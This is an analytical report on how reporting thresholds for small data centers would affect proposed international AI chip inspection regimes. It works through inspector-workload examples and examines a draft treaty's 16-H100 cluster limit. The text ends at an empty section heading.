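# Reporting thresholds and small data centers in AI chip inspections

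## What a reporting threshold decides

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor for AI workloads, such as Nvidia's H100 or Google's TPU. Companies train the most capable AI models on many thousands of these chips at once. Because the chips are expensive, specialized and physical, several proposals for an international agreement to limit AI development start by counting them. States would report where their AI chips are and how many each site holds, and inspectors would visit the sites to check the reports.

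An agreement to inspect AI chips needs a rule for small holdings. A university department may own one server with eight chips, while a cloud company may run a hundred thousand chips in a single complex. If inspectors treated both alike, they would spend most of their time on departments. A reporting threshold, or declaration threshold, is the size above which a state or an owner must report a site. Chips at smaller sites can lawfully go unreported.

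As of late November 2026, no agreement with chip inspections exists. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported in September that the two governments would start talks by November ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI). Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen in November and agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this agreement. The closest thing to a chip agreement is a declaration in which the United States and nine partners promise to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology.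 China has not signed it, and VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) mentions no inspections. Rules for small AI sites under an inspection regime therefore exist only in proposals, which borrow from older treaties on nuclear material and chemicals.

### How inspections would work

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (2025), contains the full text of a proposed treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that forbids very large training runs and brings AI chips into monitored facilities. The ban would start at 10²⁴ FLOP, the total number of arithmetic operations a training run takes.

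The process starts with a declaration, a formal report of a site and the chips in it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates declarations of ownership, which cover who has which chips and where, from declarations of use, which cover what the chips computed. A declaration of use would include model weights, training data and code, which are an AI company's most valuable secrets. Ownership is easier to disclose. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

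In routine inspections, inspectors then visit a sample of the declared sites under a regular plan, without needing any suspicion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes such a visit. If each chip carries a unique identifier, inspectors would catalog the identifiers and match them against the declared inventory. They would also add up the site's computing power and look for signs of tampering. An agreement could keep inspectors at some facilities all the time.

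Routine visits test whether a declaration is correct, but they provide little evidence of whether it is complete. To check that, the inspectorate or its member states need other sources. Wasil and colleagues list satellite and thermal images, power consumption, customs records, financial transactions and whistleblowers. If one of these raises a suspicion, it can lead to a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice visit to a suspected site, declared or not. The chemical weapons treaty provides for such visits, and Scher and colleagues include them in their draft.

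A chip inspection regime is about as strong as its weakest check. Baker and colleagues reason that a violator will choose the way of cheating that is least likely to be discovered. Excellent inspections at declared sites add little if it is easy to hide chips elsewhere.

### Exempt from what?

A small site can be exempt from monitoring of use, from routine inspection or from declaration, and the three have very different costs.

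If a site is exempt from monitoring, nobody checks what its chips compute, but the site stays on the list and inspectors can still visit to count the chips. Scher and colleagues propose a similar exemption based on the size of the job, under which training runs below 10²² FLOP need neither approval nor monitoring. Monitoring is the most intrusive of the three duties and the least ready for use. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-center computations today, but probably could after five years of serious effort. An agreement signed before then would have to rely heavily on declarations and chip counts.

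A site exempt from routine inspection reports its chips, and in an ordinary year the inspectorate doesn't contact it again. Because the inspectorate has each site's address and chip count, it can add up the chips at all such sites in a country and compare the total with sales and customs records. If something looks wrong, inspectors know where to go for a challenge inspection.

Exemption from declaration removes all of this at once, because inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared sites. Suppose they visit a tenth of the listed sites each year, picked at random, and a violator spreads forbidden work over twenty of them. The chance that at least one of the twenty gets a visit within the year is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88 percent. At a fifth of the sites per year it is almost 99 percent. If the twenty sites are small enough to stay off the list, the chance is zero, and it remains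 zero if the inspectorate hires enough people to visit every listed site every year. (A visit is not yet a discovery. An inspector may find exactly the declared chips and still not know what they were doing.)

Unlisted sites can be found only by searching from outside, which works worst on small sites. Wasil and colleagues concede that adversaries could evade such searches by spreading computing power over several smaller sites, and that coarse energy measurements may reveal only large violations. A threshold also makes finding an unlisted site weaker evidence of a breach. If every site had to be listed, the discovery would be proof, but under a threshold whoever finds one must also show that it was too big to be exempt. That may require a visit, which the host state can refuse or delay.

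There are good reasons to accept some of this downside. Baker and colleagues warn that checking small-scale computing would mean intruding on weaker clusters and even consumer hardware, and that methods that rely on sampling and approximation may not distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Scher and colleagues, whose draft is far stricter, also want a threshold high enough that ordinary people do not break the rules by accident. These arguments are stronger against monitoring and visits than against a one-page report of how many chips a laboratory owns, at least until the threshold is low enough to cover private homes.

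### Units of measurement

Proposals usually express size in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. Scher and colleagues define one H100-equivalent as 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which other texts round to 990. They also express it in Total Processing Performance (TPP), the measure used in US export rules. A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it operates on, so the H100's TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824.

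H100-equivalent figures from different sources do not always match, because they may be based on 16-bit or 8-bit speed. Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the world's stock of AI chips, uses 8-bit speed. The two measures often agree, because an H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones and most recent AI chips gain by a similar factor. But a chip that matches the H100 at 16 bits and gets no faster at 8 bits counts as one H100-equivalent by 16-bit speed and half of one by 8-bit speed. A state with many such chips could be above or below a limit depending on the measure.

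A treaty could set its threshold as a number of chips instead of a computing speed. A chip count is the easiest for an inspector, who reads identifiers and tallies them, but it counts an old chip the same as a new one several times as fast, so a fixed limit allows more computing power with every generation. It also requires a definition of an AI chip, and Scher and colleagues see no clear line between AI chips and others. They avoid this problem by adding up speed. Their rule covers any cluster that exceeds the limit and that owners could configure for AI work, whatever the maker calls the chips.

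The draft uses speed as its main unit, on the view that operations per second are the most relevant property of a chip for training. Because a site also needs memory to hold a large model while training it, the draft adds a memory test, which is meant to hinder training spread over many small sites. A cluster is over the line of 16 H100-equivalents if it exceeds either their combined speed or their combined memory of 1,280 gigabytes. Memory would be a poor unit by itself because it indicates little about how fast a site can work.

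Outsiders can sometimes measure a data center's power use without entering the building. Wasil and colleagues think an energy reading could give a reasonable estimate of a facility's computing, but they note that a violator could mask the consumption or put the data center inside a power plant. Baker and colleagues prefer accounting for chips to measuring electricity, because electricity has so many other uses. A small cluster's demand would be hard to distinguish from that of the offices around it, and more efficient chips would do more computing with the same power.

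Order value can help banks and customs officers spot suspicious purchases, but it is too imprecise to define who must declare. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to Scher and colleagues, and a bank could flag purchases of that size. But buyers can split orders or use shell companies, prices change, and a purchase record does not show where the chips are a year later.

### One building, one owner or one network

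Most thresholds apply per site, so the result depends on what counts as a site. A company might have ten server rooms in ten buildings, each with 15 H100-equivalents. All ten rooms are exempt if the limit is 16 per building, but if the same limit applies to everything an owner holds, the company has 150 and must declare them.

A per-building threshold is the easiest for inspectors to apply, but a violator can evade it by renting rooms in more buildings. A threshold based on ownership prevents this, but the owner can still put each room in the name of a different firm. Baker and colleagues nevertheless take the ownership approach, treating chips in many locations as one cluster if a single entity controls them. Disputes would then be about which firms control which others.

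In their draft, Scher and colleagues count chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, if links totaling more than 25 gigabits per second join their host machines, or if they are networked to perform workloads together. The 25-gigabit figure is higher than the speed of internet connections outside data centers, so a home computer does not become part of a cluster by going online. The location test can group unrelated chips. Three servers with eight H100s each, in one building, form a cluster of 24 even if they belong to three unrelated tenants. The workload test can miss a cluster because it depends on what the owners do with the chips, and an inspector who finds ten unconnected rooms of chips today cannot tell whether they will work together next month.

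Regulators face the same choice. A planned US export rule would cover "data centers or networks" above 12 million TPP, according to UA.News' *US prepares AI chip licensing for foreign data centers*, which relays a TechCrunch report. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold is equivalent to about 758 H100s.

How much the definition matters depends on whether separate sites can train one model together. Harack and colleagues assume that sites can do this with minimal loss of efficiency, and conclude that verification must extend to small data centers. They call the assumption pessimistic and adopt it to make their proposals robust, so it is not evidence that training across sites works at scale.

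### What a threshold saves and what it leaves out

A reporting threshold determines how much inspection work is saved and how much compute is exempt. The work saved, in processing declarations and visiting sites, depends mainly on the number of sites below the threshold. Exempt compute is the total computing power of those sites. Because the threshold applies to each site separately, it does not limit this total. With a threshold of 100 H100-equivalents, 500 sites with 90 each would all be exempt, though together they hold 45,000. An aggregate cap, which limits a state's total exempt compute, would close this gap, but a state could hardly show that it respects the cap unless someone counts the small sites.

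Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total. That seems right, because a training run needs a certain amount of computing no matter how much exists elsewhere. A violator can also combine several sources, such as exempt sites and unreported hours at declared ones. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin for this, for example by setting each separate limit at half the amount that would matter overall.

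Both quantities therefore have to be compared with a third, the compute needed for a violation. Legal limits on training set a total amount of compute, not the size of a site. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) explains that the EU AI Act, for instance, presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A run's total compute is the number of H100-equivalents times 989 trillion operations per second, times the fraction of that speed the chips achieve in practice, times the length of the run in seconds. At 40 percent of peak speed, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 H100-days. A thousand H100s would finish it in about a month, and a hundred would take about ten months.

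The proposals differ widely on this third quantity, which explains much of the difference between their thresholds. Baker and colleagues want to oversee frontier AI, and they define large-scale use as thousands of high-end chips working for several months. Three thousand H100s running for three months would perform roughly 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the amount at which Scher and colleagues would ban a training run. A country with 1,000 H100-equivalents at exempt sites would be a minor concern under the first standard, but it could be a month away from violating the second if the sites could work together on one training run.

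Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it falls to a third of its previous level each year. At that rate, a threshold would have to fall to a ninth of its original level within two years to give the same protection. They propose restricting research on AI algorithms largely for this reason.

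## How much computing power small sites hold, and what inspecting them would cost

Exempting small sites would leave few AI chips uninspected if nearly all of them are in a few hundred large buildings, but many if a fifth are in server rooms. No public dataset appears to break down AI chips by site size. Researchers have estimated who owns the chips, listed the largest clusters, and counted data centers without separating AI chips from ordinary servers. These figures give only a loose limit on how many AI chips small sites could hold.

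### Who owns the chips

By the end of 2025, manufacturers had sold AI chips with the computing power of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Elsewhere it gives the five companies' share as about two-thirds, so the figure is uncertain by several points. Google held about a quarter of the world total and Chinese companies just over 5 percent, not counting smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). All these figures measure computing power by 8-bit speed, or by 16-bit speed for chips that cannot run 8-bit operations.

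Epoch AI divides each manufacturer's sales among the buyers. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, and Nvidia says its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-center revenue. Epoch combines this with analysts' estimates of what each customer bought and with the investment figures the customers publish. The method works for companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year, but it can't identify small buyers, such as a hospital that bought one server through a distributor.

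Such a hospital falls into a category that Epoch AI labels "Other". Epoch says it has no definitive breakdown, but it names the main groups. The most important are probably the neoclouds, newer and smaller cloud companies that mostly rent out AI chips and number at least in the dozens. Another group is "sovereign AI", Nvidia's term for projects that governments outside the United States support. These projects brought in about 15 percent of Nvidia's data-center revenue in 2025, but companies own most of them, so they overlap with the neoclouds. The category also includes businesses that buy their own chips for more control or data privacy, and research organizations such as the US national laboratories.

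Subtraction gives a rough estimate of how much all these owners hold. If the five large companies own 71 percent of the 20 million H100-equivalents and Chinese companies own 5 percent, everyone else owns 24 percent, or 4.8 million. Epoch attributes about 550,000 of these to Elon Musk's AI company xAI and about 850,000 to CoreWeave, the largest neocloud, which leaves about 3.4 million.

Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the remainder. A neocloud is more likely to run a site with thousands of chips than one with eight. But CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. If that is true of computing power, those 15 own less than 850,000 H100-equivalents, and more than 2.5 million belong to even smaller clouds, clouds in other regions, businesses and laboratories. These other owners probably hold most of the chips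 at small sites.

Many of the chips sold were not yet running. Epoch estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were operating at the end of 2025 if installation takes one quarter after the sale, or about 12 million if it takes two. On these assumptions, another 4 to 8 million H100-equivalents were in transit, at server assemblers, or in storage until a building had power. CoreWeave alone probably had 79,000 chips waiting for electricity. An agreement that defines a site as a working data center would miss all of these. A warehouse with 5,000 boxed chips uses almost no power, but its owner could ship them anywhere within days.

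### Owners and sites

A company's chip total does not show whether the chips are in one place or a hundred. Epoch estimates that Oracle bought just over 500,000 H100-equivalents from Nvidia in the first three quarters of 2025 and sent about half of them to a single campus in Abilene, Texas. The ownership data do not show where the other half went. xAI keeps nearly all its chips at two sites near Memphis. ABI Research counts 105 data centers in the United States for Amazon's cloud division and 14 for CoreWeave, but its count includes data centers without AI chips.

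Many small owners rent space in a colocation center, a building whose operator provides power, cooling and security for many companies' hardware. A firm with 16 chips in such a building is a small owner at a large site, so a threshold per owner could exempt it where a threshold per building would not. A telephone company, by contrast, may be a large owner with many small sites, because its equipment sits in thousands of closets along its network.

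Epoch's ownership data also does not cover which country the chips are in, and US cloud companies often build abroad, so a government could not use these figures to find out how much computing power is on its own territory. A list of users would not help much either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much computing power the largest AI developers use, but OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so their usage is spread over buildings that other companies own and would declare.

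Existing lists of actual sites focus on the largest ones. Epoch AI maintains a dataset of GPU clusters, which it defines as large groups of AI chips on one continuous campus. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the most common type of AI chip.) For most of the period the dataset covers, a cluster qualifies only if, when it began operating, it had at least 1 percent of the computing power of the largest known cluster. For clusters built after 2024, the minimum is 1,000 H100-equivalents. The researchers found the clusters through web searches, news articles, supercomputer rankings and rental marketplaces, where a small cluster is unlikely to appear.

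Such a list cannot show what a threshold of 1,000 would leave out, because the list leaves out the same sites. Fitting a curve to the large clusters and extending it downward could mislead, because cloud companies build campuses for different reasons than universities buy single servers, and the number of campuses may have little to do with the number of university servers. Subtracting the listed sites from the world total doesn't work either. Epoch's separate collection of large AI data centers covers less than half of the estimated stock, so most of what is missing from it could be large sites that nobody has listed yet.

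### Counting server rooms

The United States has no federal register of data centers, and some owners hide their locations for security or competitive reasons, as Pew Research Center explains. Data Center Map, an industry database that Pew cites, lists more than 4,000, including some still under development. By contrast, the research firm IDC counted 2.94 million "datacenters" in the country for 2012, according to APMdigest's *US Datacenters Growing in Size But Declining in Numbers, Says IDC*.

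The numbers differ by a factor of about 700, mostly because of what they include. IDC counted server rooms and closets, and its 2.94 million sites averaged about 208 square feet each, or 611 million square feet in total. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* notes that some analysts count only data centers that occupy whole buildings. Even the "smaller" data centers in Pew's description hold about 500 to 2,000 servers. A site with 500 servers and eight H100s in each would have 4,000 H100-equivalents, far above any threshold in this section. Almost all the sites that a threshold of 16 or 100 would exempt are found in broad counts like IDC's.

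None of these figures separates rooms with AI chips from rooms with mail servers. The United States would have about 29,000 small AI sites if one in a hundred of IDC's sites had an AI server today, or 2,900 if one in a thousand did. IDC's count is also old, and companies have since moved much of their computing out of their own buildings. Large data centers run by cloud and colocation companies housed about 20 percent of US servers in 2014 and 74 percent in 2023, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (2025).

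The laboratory's report, which the US Congress requested, contains the most detailed public description of where servers are. It divides data centers into nine types. The four smallest, which average under 150 square feet, are telephone companies' network closets and the server rooms of commercial and industrial sites, small and medium-sized businesses, and large companies' branch offices. Data centers that companies run for their own use average 2,700 square feet, and a single module of a giant cloud campus averages 30,000. The researchers could draw on operators and commercial databases to locate large commercial data centers, but they could only estimate where small and midsize in-house ones were likely to be.

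If AI chips were distributed like other servers, about a quarter of them would be outside the large commercial data centers. The researchers instead assigned half of the servers with AI accelerators to giant cloud campuses and half to large colocation centers. Their model therefore has no AI chips at small sites, but this is an assumption rather than a finding. It is reasonable for a study of electricity use, since moving a few percent of the AI servers into closets would hardly change the national total. For setting a reporting threshold, however, it leaves out the chips that matter most.

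The laboratory has since updated its estimates. Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, put the number of servers running in the United States in 2024 at 30.9 million, of which 4.2 million had AI accelerators. They keep the older methods wherever they do not describe a change, and they describe none for the assignment of AI servers to sites. Suppose that only 1 percent of the 4.2 million, or 42,000 servers, were in small rooms with two servers each. There would then be 21,000 such rooms. (Many would be weak by current standards, because the laboratory also counts servers with two modest chips for running finished models.)

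Even small purchases of AI hardware now add more computing power than they used to. In 2018 manufacturers shipped no rack-scale systems, which connect dozens of AI chips in a single cabinet. By 2025 these systems contained more than 4 percent of all servers shipped, and Smith and colleagues expect almost 17 percent in 2030. One popular model has 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Epoch counts 100,000 Blackwells as about 250,000 H100-equivalents, so one of these cabinets has about 180 H100-equivalents and an ordinary server with eight Blackwells has 20. A laboratory that replaces one old server with a new one may therefore cross a threshold of 16 without adding any servers. Smith and colleagues assume that an AI server stays in use for five years on average, so the older, smaller machines will remain in use until about the end of the decade.

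### A worked example

The real distribution of computing power across sites is uncertain, but a hypothetical example can show how a threshold works. The example assumes a country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, roughly what Epoch estimates Chinese companies own. The numbers and sizes of the sites below are made up and do not describe any real country.

The inspection times are also assumptions. An inspector-day is one inspector working for one day. A visit to a small site takes four inspector-days, for example two inspectors who each travel for a day and work on site for a day. A site with 30 chips takes no longer than one with four chips, because most of the time goes into travel, access and paperwork. The largest sites take 60 inspector-days, for example six inspectors working for ten days.

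| Number of sites | H100-equivalents per site | Total H100-equivalents | Inspector-days per visit | Inspector-days for all sites | H100-equivalents checked per inspector-day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 40,000 | 800,000 | 60 | 1,200 | 667 |
| 200 | 600 | 120,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 60 |
| 2,000 | 30 | 60,000 | 4 | 8,000 | 7.5 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 4 | 20,000 | 1 |
| **7,220** | | **1,000,000** | | **31,200** | **32** |

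In a day at one of the largest sites, inspectors check 667 times as much computing power as in a day at one of the smallest. If they visited every site once a year, they would spend almost two-thirds of their time on 2 percent of the chips. Three possible thresholds would change the workload as follows.

| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Exempt sites | Exempt compute | Inspector-days left |
|---|---|---|---|
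| None | 0 | 0 | 31,200 |
| 16 | 5,000 (69%) | 20,000 (2%) | 11,200 |
| 100 | 7,000 (97%) | 80,000 (8%) | 3,200 |
| 1,000 | 7,200 (99.7%) | 200,000 (20%) | 1,200 |

Each increase in the threshold exempts more computing power per inspector-day saved than the one before. A threshold of 16 saves 20,000 inspector-days and exempts 20,000 H100-equivalents, or one for each day saved. Raising it to 100 saves another 8,000 days and exempts 7.5 H100-equivalents per day saved. Raising it from 100 to 1,000 saves only 2,000 more days and exempts 60 per day saved. A threshold of 100 already removes nine-tenths of the work, so only an inspectorate that was very short of staff would want to go to 1,000.

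The exemptions could matter even though the percentages are small. Two percent of this country's chips is 20 times the thousand H100s that could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about a month, if they could work together.

The result assumes that each visit to a small site takes four days of an inspector's time. If one inspector could check a small site in one day, visiting all 7,000 would take 7,000 days instead of 28,000, and the full workload would fall to 10,200 days. A threshold of 16 would then save 5,000 days rather than 20,000. Visiting only a sample of the small sites each year would also reduce the workload. Neither change would affect how much computing power a threshold leaves out.

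A rough check against Epoch's ownership figures suggests that the invented country probably has a larger share of its chips at small sites than the world as a whole. If 8 percent of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were at sites with fewer than 100, that would be 1.6 million, or almost half of the 3.4 million held by smaller owners outside China. That seems high if neoclouds own most of those chips. If 20 percent were at sites with fewer than 1,000, that would be 4 million, more than these owners have in total, so the large companies or Chinese owners would need to keep some of their chips at small sites too.

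In an individual country, the share of computing power at small sites can be quite different from the world average. The giant campuses of a few US companies dominate the global total, and many countries have no such campuses. If a country's 2,000 H100-equivalents were all at universities and hospitals, a reporting threshold of 1,000 could exempt all of them.

### How this compares with nuclear inspections

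The best-known international inspectorate is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. In 2024 it carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field at over 1,300 facilities worldwide, according to DevelopmentAid. Its work that year covered 190 states, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

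Visiting every site in the invented country once a year would take 7,220 visits, more than twice the IAEA's worldwide number, for a country with a twentieth of the world's AI chips. A threshold of 16 would reduce this to 2,220 visits, a threshold of 100 to 220, and a threshold of 1,000 to 20. The comparison with the IAEA is rough, because its "activities" vary in length and may not each correspond to one visit. The agency also averaged more than two activities per facility, while the example assumes one visit per site. If chip sites needed two visits each, the example's totals would double.

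Worldwide, there would be too many small sites to manage. Twenty countries like the invented one would hold 20 million H100-equivalents at 144,400 sites, and visiting each site once would take 624,000 inspector-days. If each inspector spends 100 days a year in the field, that would require 6,240 inspectors, plus managers, analysts and technicians. A threshold of 16 would leave 44,400 sites and require 2,240 inspectors. A threshold of 100 would leave 4,400 sites and require 640 inspectors. They would make somewhat more visits than the IAEA does now, so states have at least been willing to run an organization of roughly this size. A threshold of 1,000 would leave 400 sites and require about 240 inspectors.

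### If there are more small sites than expected

The number of small sites is the least certain part of the example, so the two versions here vary it. With few small sites, the country has 24 sites of 40,000 H100-equivalents each, 50 of 600, 300 of 30 and 250 of 4. With many, it has 15 of 40,000, 300 of 600, 4,000 of 30 and 25,000 of 4. Both versions total 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, and visits take as long as before.

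| Threshold (H100-equivalents) | Few small sites: exempt compute | Few: inspector-days left | Original example: exempt compute | Original: inspector-days left | Many small sites: exempt compute | Many: inspector-days left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4,140 | 0 | 31,200 | 0 | 119,900 |
| 16 | 0.1% | 3,140 | 2% | 11,200 | 10% | 19,900 |
| 100 | 1% | 1,940 | 8% | 3,200 | 22% | 3,900 |
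| 1,000 | 4% | 1,440 | 20% | 1,200 | 40% | 900 |

A reporting threshold saves the most work in the countries where it leaves out the most chips. If a country has few small sites, a threshold of 100 is almost harmless but barely necessary, because visiting every site takes only 4,140 days. If it has many, the same threshold saves 116,000 days but leaves more than a fifth of the country's computing power unreported.

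The inspectorate could not easily tell whether a country had many small sites. With a threshold of 100, its yearly workload would be 3,200 days in the original example and 3,900 in the version with many small sites, but exempt compute would rise from 80,000 to 220,000 H100-equivalents. Even after confirming that declarations for 780,000 H100-equivalents were correct, inspectors could not tell from them whether the country had another 20,000 or another 220,000.

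Sales figures would not establish how much computing power small sites hold. The subtraction works only if the error in the total is smaller than the quantity left over. Epoch's estimate for the custom chips that Google owns runs from 3.1 to 4.5 million H100-equivalents. That gap of 1.4 million is about 7 percent of the world's stock, nearly as much as all sites below 100 would hold if the whole world matched the original example. National totals are even less reliable. Smith and colleagues had to assume that all custom AI chips go to the United States, because their data source gives only a worldwide number. Manufacturers could provide exact sales records under an agreement, but they often sell to server assemblers and may not know where a chip ends up.

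A threshold can also lead owners to split their sites into smaller ones. Suppose the owners of the 200 sites with 600 H100-equivalents each divided every site among seven buildings of about 86 each. In the original example, a threshold of 100 would then exempt 200,000 H100-equivalents, as many as a threshold of 1,000 did before. Most owners would have no reason to go to this expense, but a government that wanted to hide computing power might. The inspectorate could not then distinguish the 1,400 new small sites from ordinary ones without a record of what existed before the split.

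### A full count before any exemption

All of this favors requiring a full declaration at the start and granting exemptions later. Every owner of data-center AI chips, down to a single server, would report once how many it has, of what type and where. The inspectorate could then see how many sites in each country have fewer than 16, 100 or 1,000 chips, and choose a threshold knowing what inspections would cost. It could also use the declarations as a baseline. If a country reported 300 small sites in the first year and sellers' records later suggested there were 2,000, inspectors would have reason to ask about the difference.

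Checking forms takes much less work than visiting sites. If each form takes an hour to check, the 7,220 sites in the original example would require a one-time total of about 900 working days. The version with many small sites has 29,315 sites, and checking their forms would take about 3,700 days, compared with 119,900 to visit them all. Owners would have some work to do too, but most have few chips to list, and the serial numbers are on the equipment or the invoice.

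There are three serious objections to a full count. The first is that some owners of small sites will make mistakes or never hear of the duty, so the count will be too low and honest laboratories will technically be in breach. An agreement could deal with this by allowing late corrections without penalty. The second is that a violator will not report its hidden sites. This is true of every declaration, but the main purpose of the full count is to show how much lawful computing power sits at small sites, where a violator's chips would otherwise be hard to tell apart from everyone else's. The third is that a list of every AI server in a country could help thieves and spies. The inspectorate could limit the damage by publishing only totals, and by having national authorities collect small owners' exact addresses and release them when there is a reason for a visit.

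A single count would soon be out of date. Epoch estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so a declaration from the end of 2024 would have covered about a third of what existed a year later. While the stock grows this fast, owners would need to repeat the full count every year or two, or sellers would need to report each new delivery and its destination.

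## The 16-H100 threshold in a draft international agreement

The most specific proposal for a size limit is the draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published in November 2025. It sets a single limit of 16 H100-equivalents, measured by 16-bit speed. A state must declare every larger cluster, keep it in a monitored facility, and accept continuous checks on what the chips compute. None of these duties applies below the limit. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses that need further study, but MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement, published in May, kept the limit at 16.

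### What counts as a cluster

The draft calls a group of chips above the limit a "covered chip cluster", and chips belong to the same cluster if they share a location, a fast link or a workload. MIRI concedes in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* that this definition left "a sort of loophole" for training spread over many small clusters. It later tried to close the loophole with the memory limit.

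The wording also leaves a gap at exactly 16 H100-equivalents. A covered cluster has more than 16, while the exemption applies to chips with less than 16, so a laboratory with two standard H100 servers is in neither group. The gap would be easy to fix, but it affects a common cluster size. MIRI compares 16 H100-equivalents to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. If many labs own about that much, a small change in the limit would cover or exempt many of them at once.

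Owners of exempt chips still may not combine them into a larger cluster, rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring, or use them for banned training. But nobody routinely checks, and the draft has no aggregate cap on a state's exempt compute. States need only make "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales and notice when someone assembles a new cluster. Scher and colleagues considered registering every chip and decided against it, partly because they do not expect many loose chips to be missing from the records once states have cataloged all the clusters. They offer no count to support this, and no public data would settle it.

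### The reasons for 16

The 16-H100 threshold is designed to fit the draft's limits on training runs, which are 10²² FLOP for monitoring and 10²⁴ for the ban. An H100 can perform about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers. The paper assumes that a training run achieves half of this, which it calls realistic but optimistic. Sixteen chips then perform 16 × 990 trillion, or 1.584 × 10¹⁶, operations per second. At that rate, they reach 10²² FLOP in about 631,000 seconds, or 7.3 days, and 10²⁴ in two years. The owner of an exempt cluster could therefore pass the monitoring level, but the paper calls a banned run "somewhat impractical".

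The estimate of 29,000 H100-days for 10²⁴ FLOP assumes that chips run at 40 percent of their 16-bit speed. At that rate, the two runs would take 18 days and five years. The faster assumption is safer for setting a limit because a violator may use its chips efficiently.

The draft also bans post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP, and a violator with 16 H100s could break this ban much sooner. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. At the speed the paper assumes, 16 H100s reach 10²³ FLOP in 73 days. The paper's reasons for choosing 16 compare the cluster only with the other two limits. Yet the post-training ban exists because developers have openly released many powerful models, which a violator could use as a starting point. The memory of 16 H100s is too small to retrain the largest open models in full, but smaller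 ones would fit. For a banned post-training run to take two years as well, the chip threshold would have to be 1.6 H100s, which no state could enforce.

Another reason for the threshold of 16 is to spare ordinary people, very few of whom own half a million dollars' worth of AI chips. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so the limit equals about 48 to 160 PCs. A family with a few gaming computers is far below it. A gaming café or an animation studio with 100 powerful PCs in one building might exceed it, because the draft counts hardware that owners could effectively repurpose for AI. The negotiators would have to exclude such businesses in the detailed definition of an AI chip, which the draft leaves to an annex.

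The authors also chose 16 because smaller clusters are harder to find. They think data centers with 100,000 chips are easy to find and those with 10,000 probably are too. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. They consider even 16 challenging and anything lower increasingly infeasible. The concerns about search and ordinary owners are both reasons not to set the threshold below 16, while only the training arithmetic is a reason not to set it higher.

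### Moving small clusters

A data center with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can usually stay where it is and become a monitored facility. Owners of clusters with fewer than 1,000 have to move their chips into shared facilities, but they keep ownership and can still use the chips remotely for permitted work. Scher and colleagues do not consider this overly onerous, because cloud customers already work this way. Governments could also buy the chips or subsidize the electricity at the new site. Scher and colleagues suggest that the US government could use eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes in return for compensation.

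The comparison with cloud computing is fair for owners who bought chips because buying was cheaper than renting. It is less convincing for a hospital that bought a server to keep patient data in its own building. The hospital would lose that benefit at a shared facility, and inspectors there might rerun some of its declared jobs to check them, which could expose the data.

Moving the clusters would make later inspections much cheaper. In the invented country with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, 2,200 sites have between 16 and 1,000 each, and together they hold 180,000. If observing a move takes as long as a visit, inspectors would need 10,000 days to observe them all, once. The chips would then fit into five facilities of the largest size, which take 300 inspector-days a year to visit instead of 10,000. (Continuous monitoring, which the draft requires, would cost more than yearly visits in either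 case.)

The obligation to move also gives owners a strong reason to get below the limit. A laboratory with 30 H100s could keep all of them on campus if it put 15 in each of two buildings without a fast link between them. The draft forbids owners to break up a cluster to escape the rules, but to enforce this, an inspector would have to know that the cluster had existed. If all 2,000 sites with 30 chips in the invented country split their clusters successfully, the country's exempt compute would rise from 20,000 to 80,000 H100-equivalents, the same as under a threshold of 100.

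### Finding clusters that owners do not report

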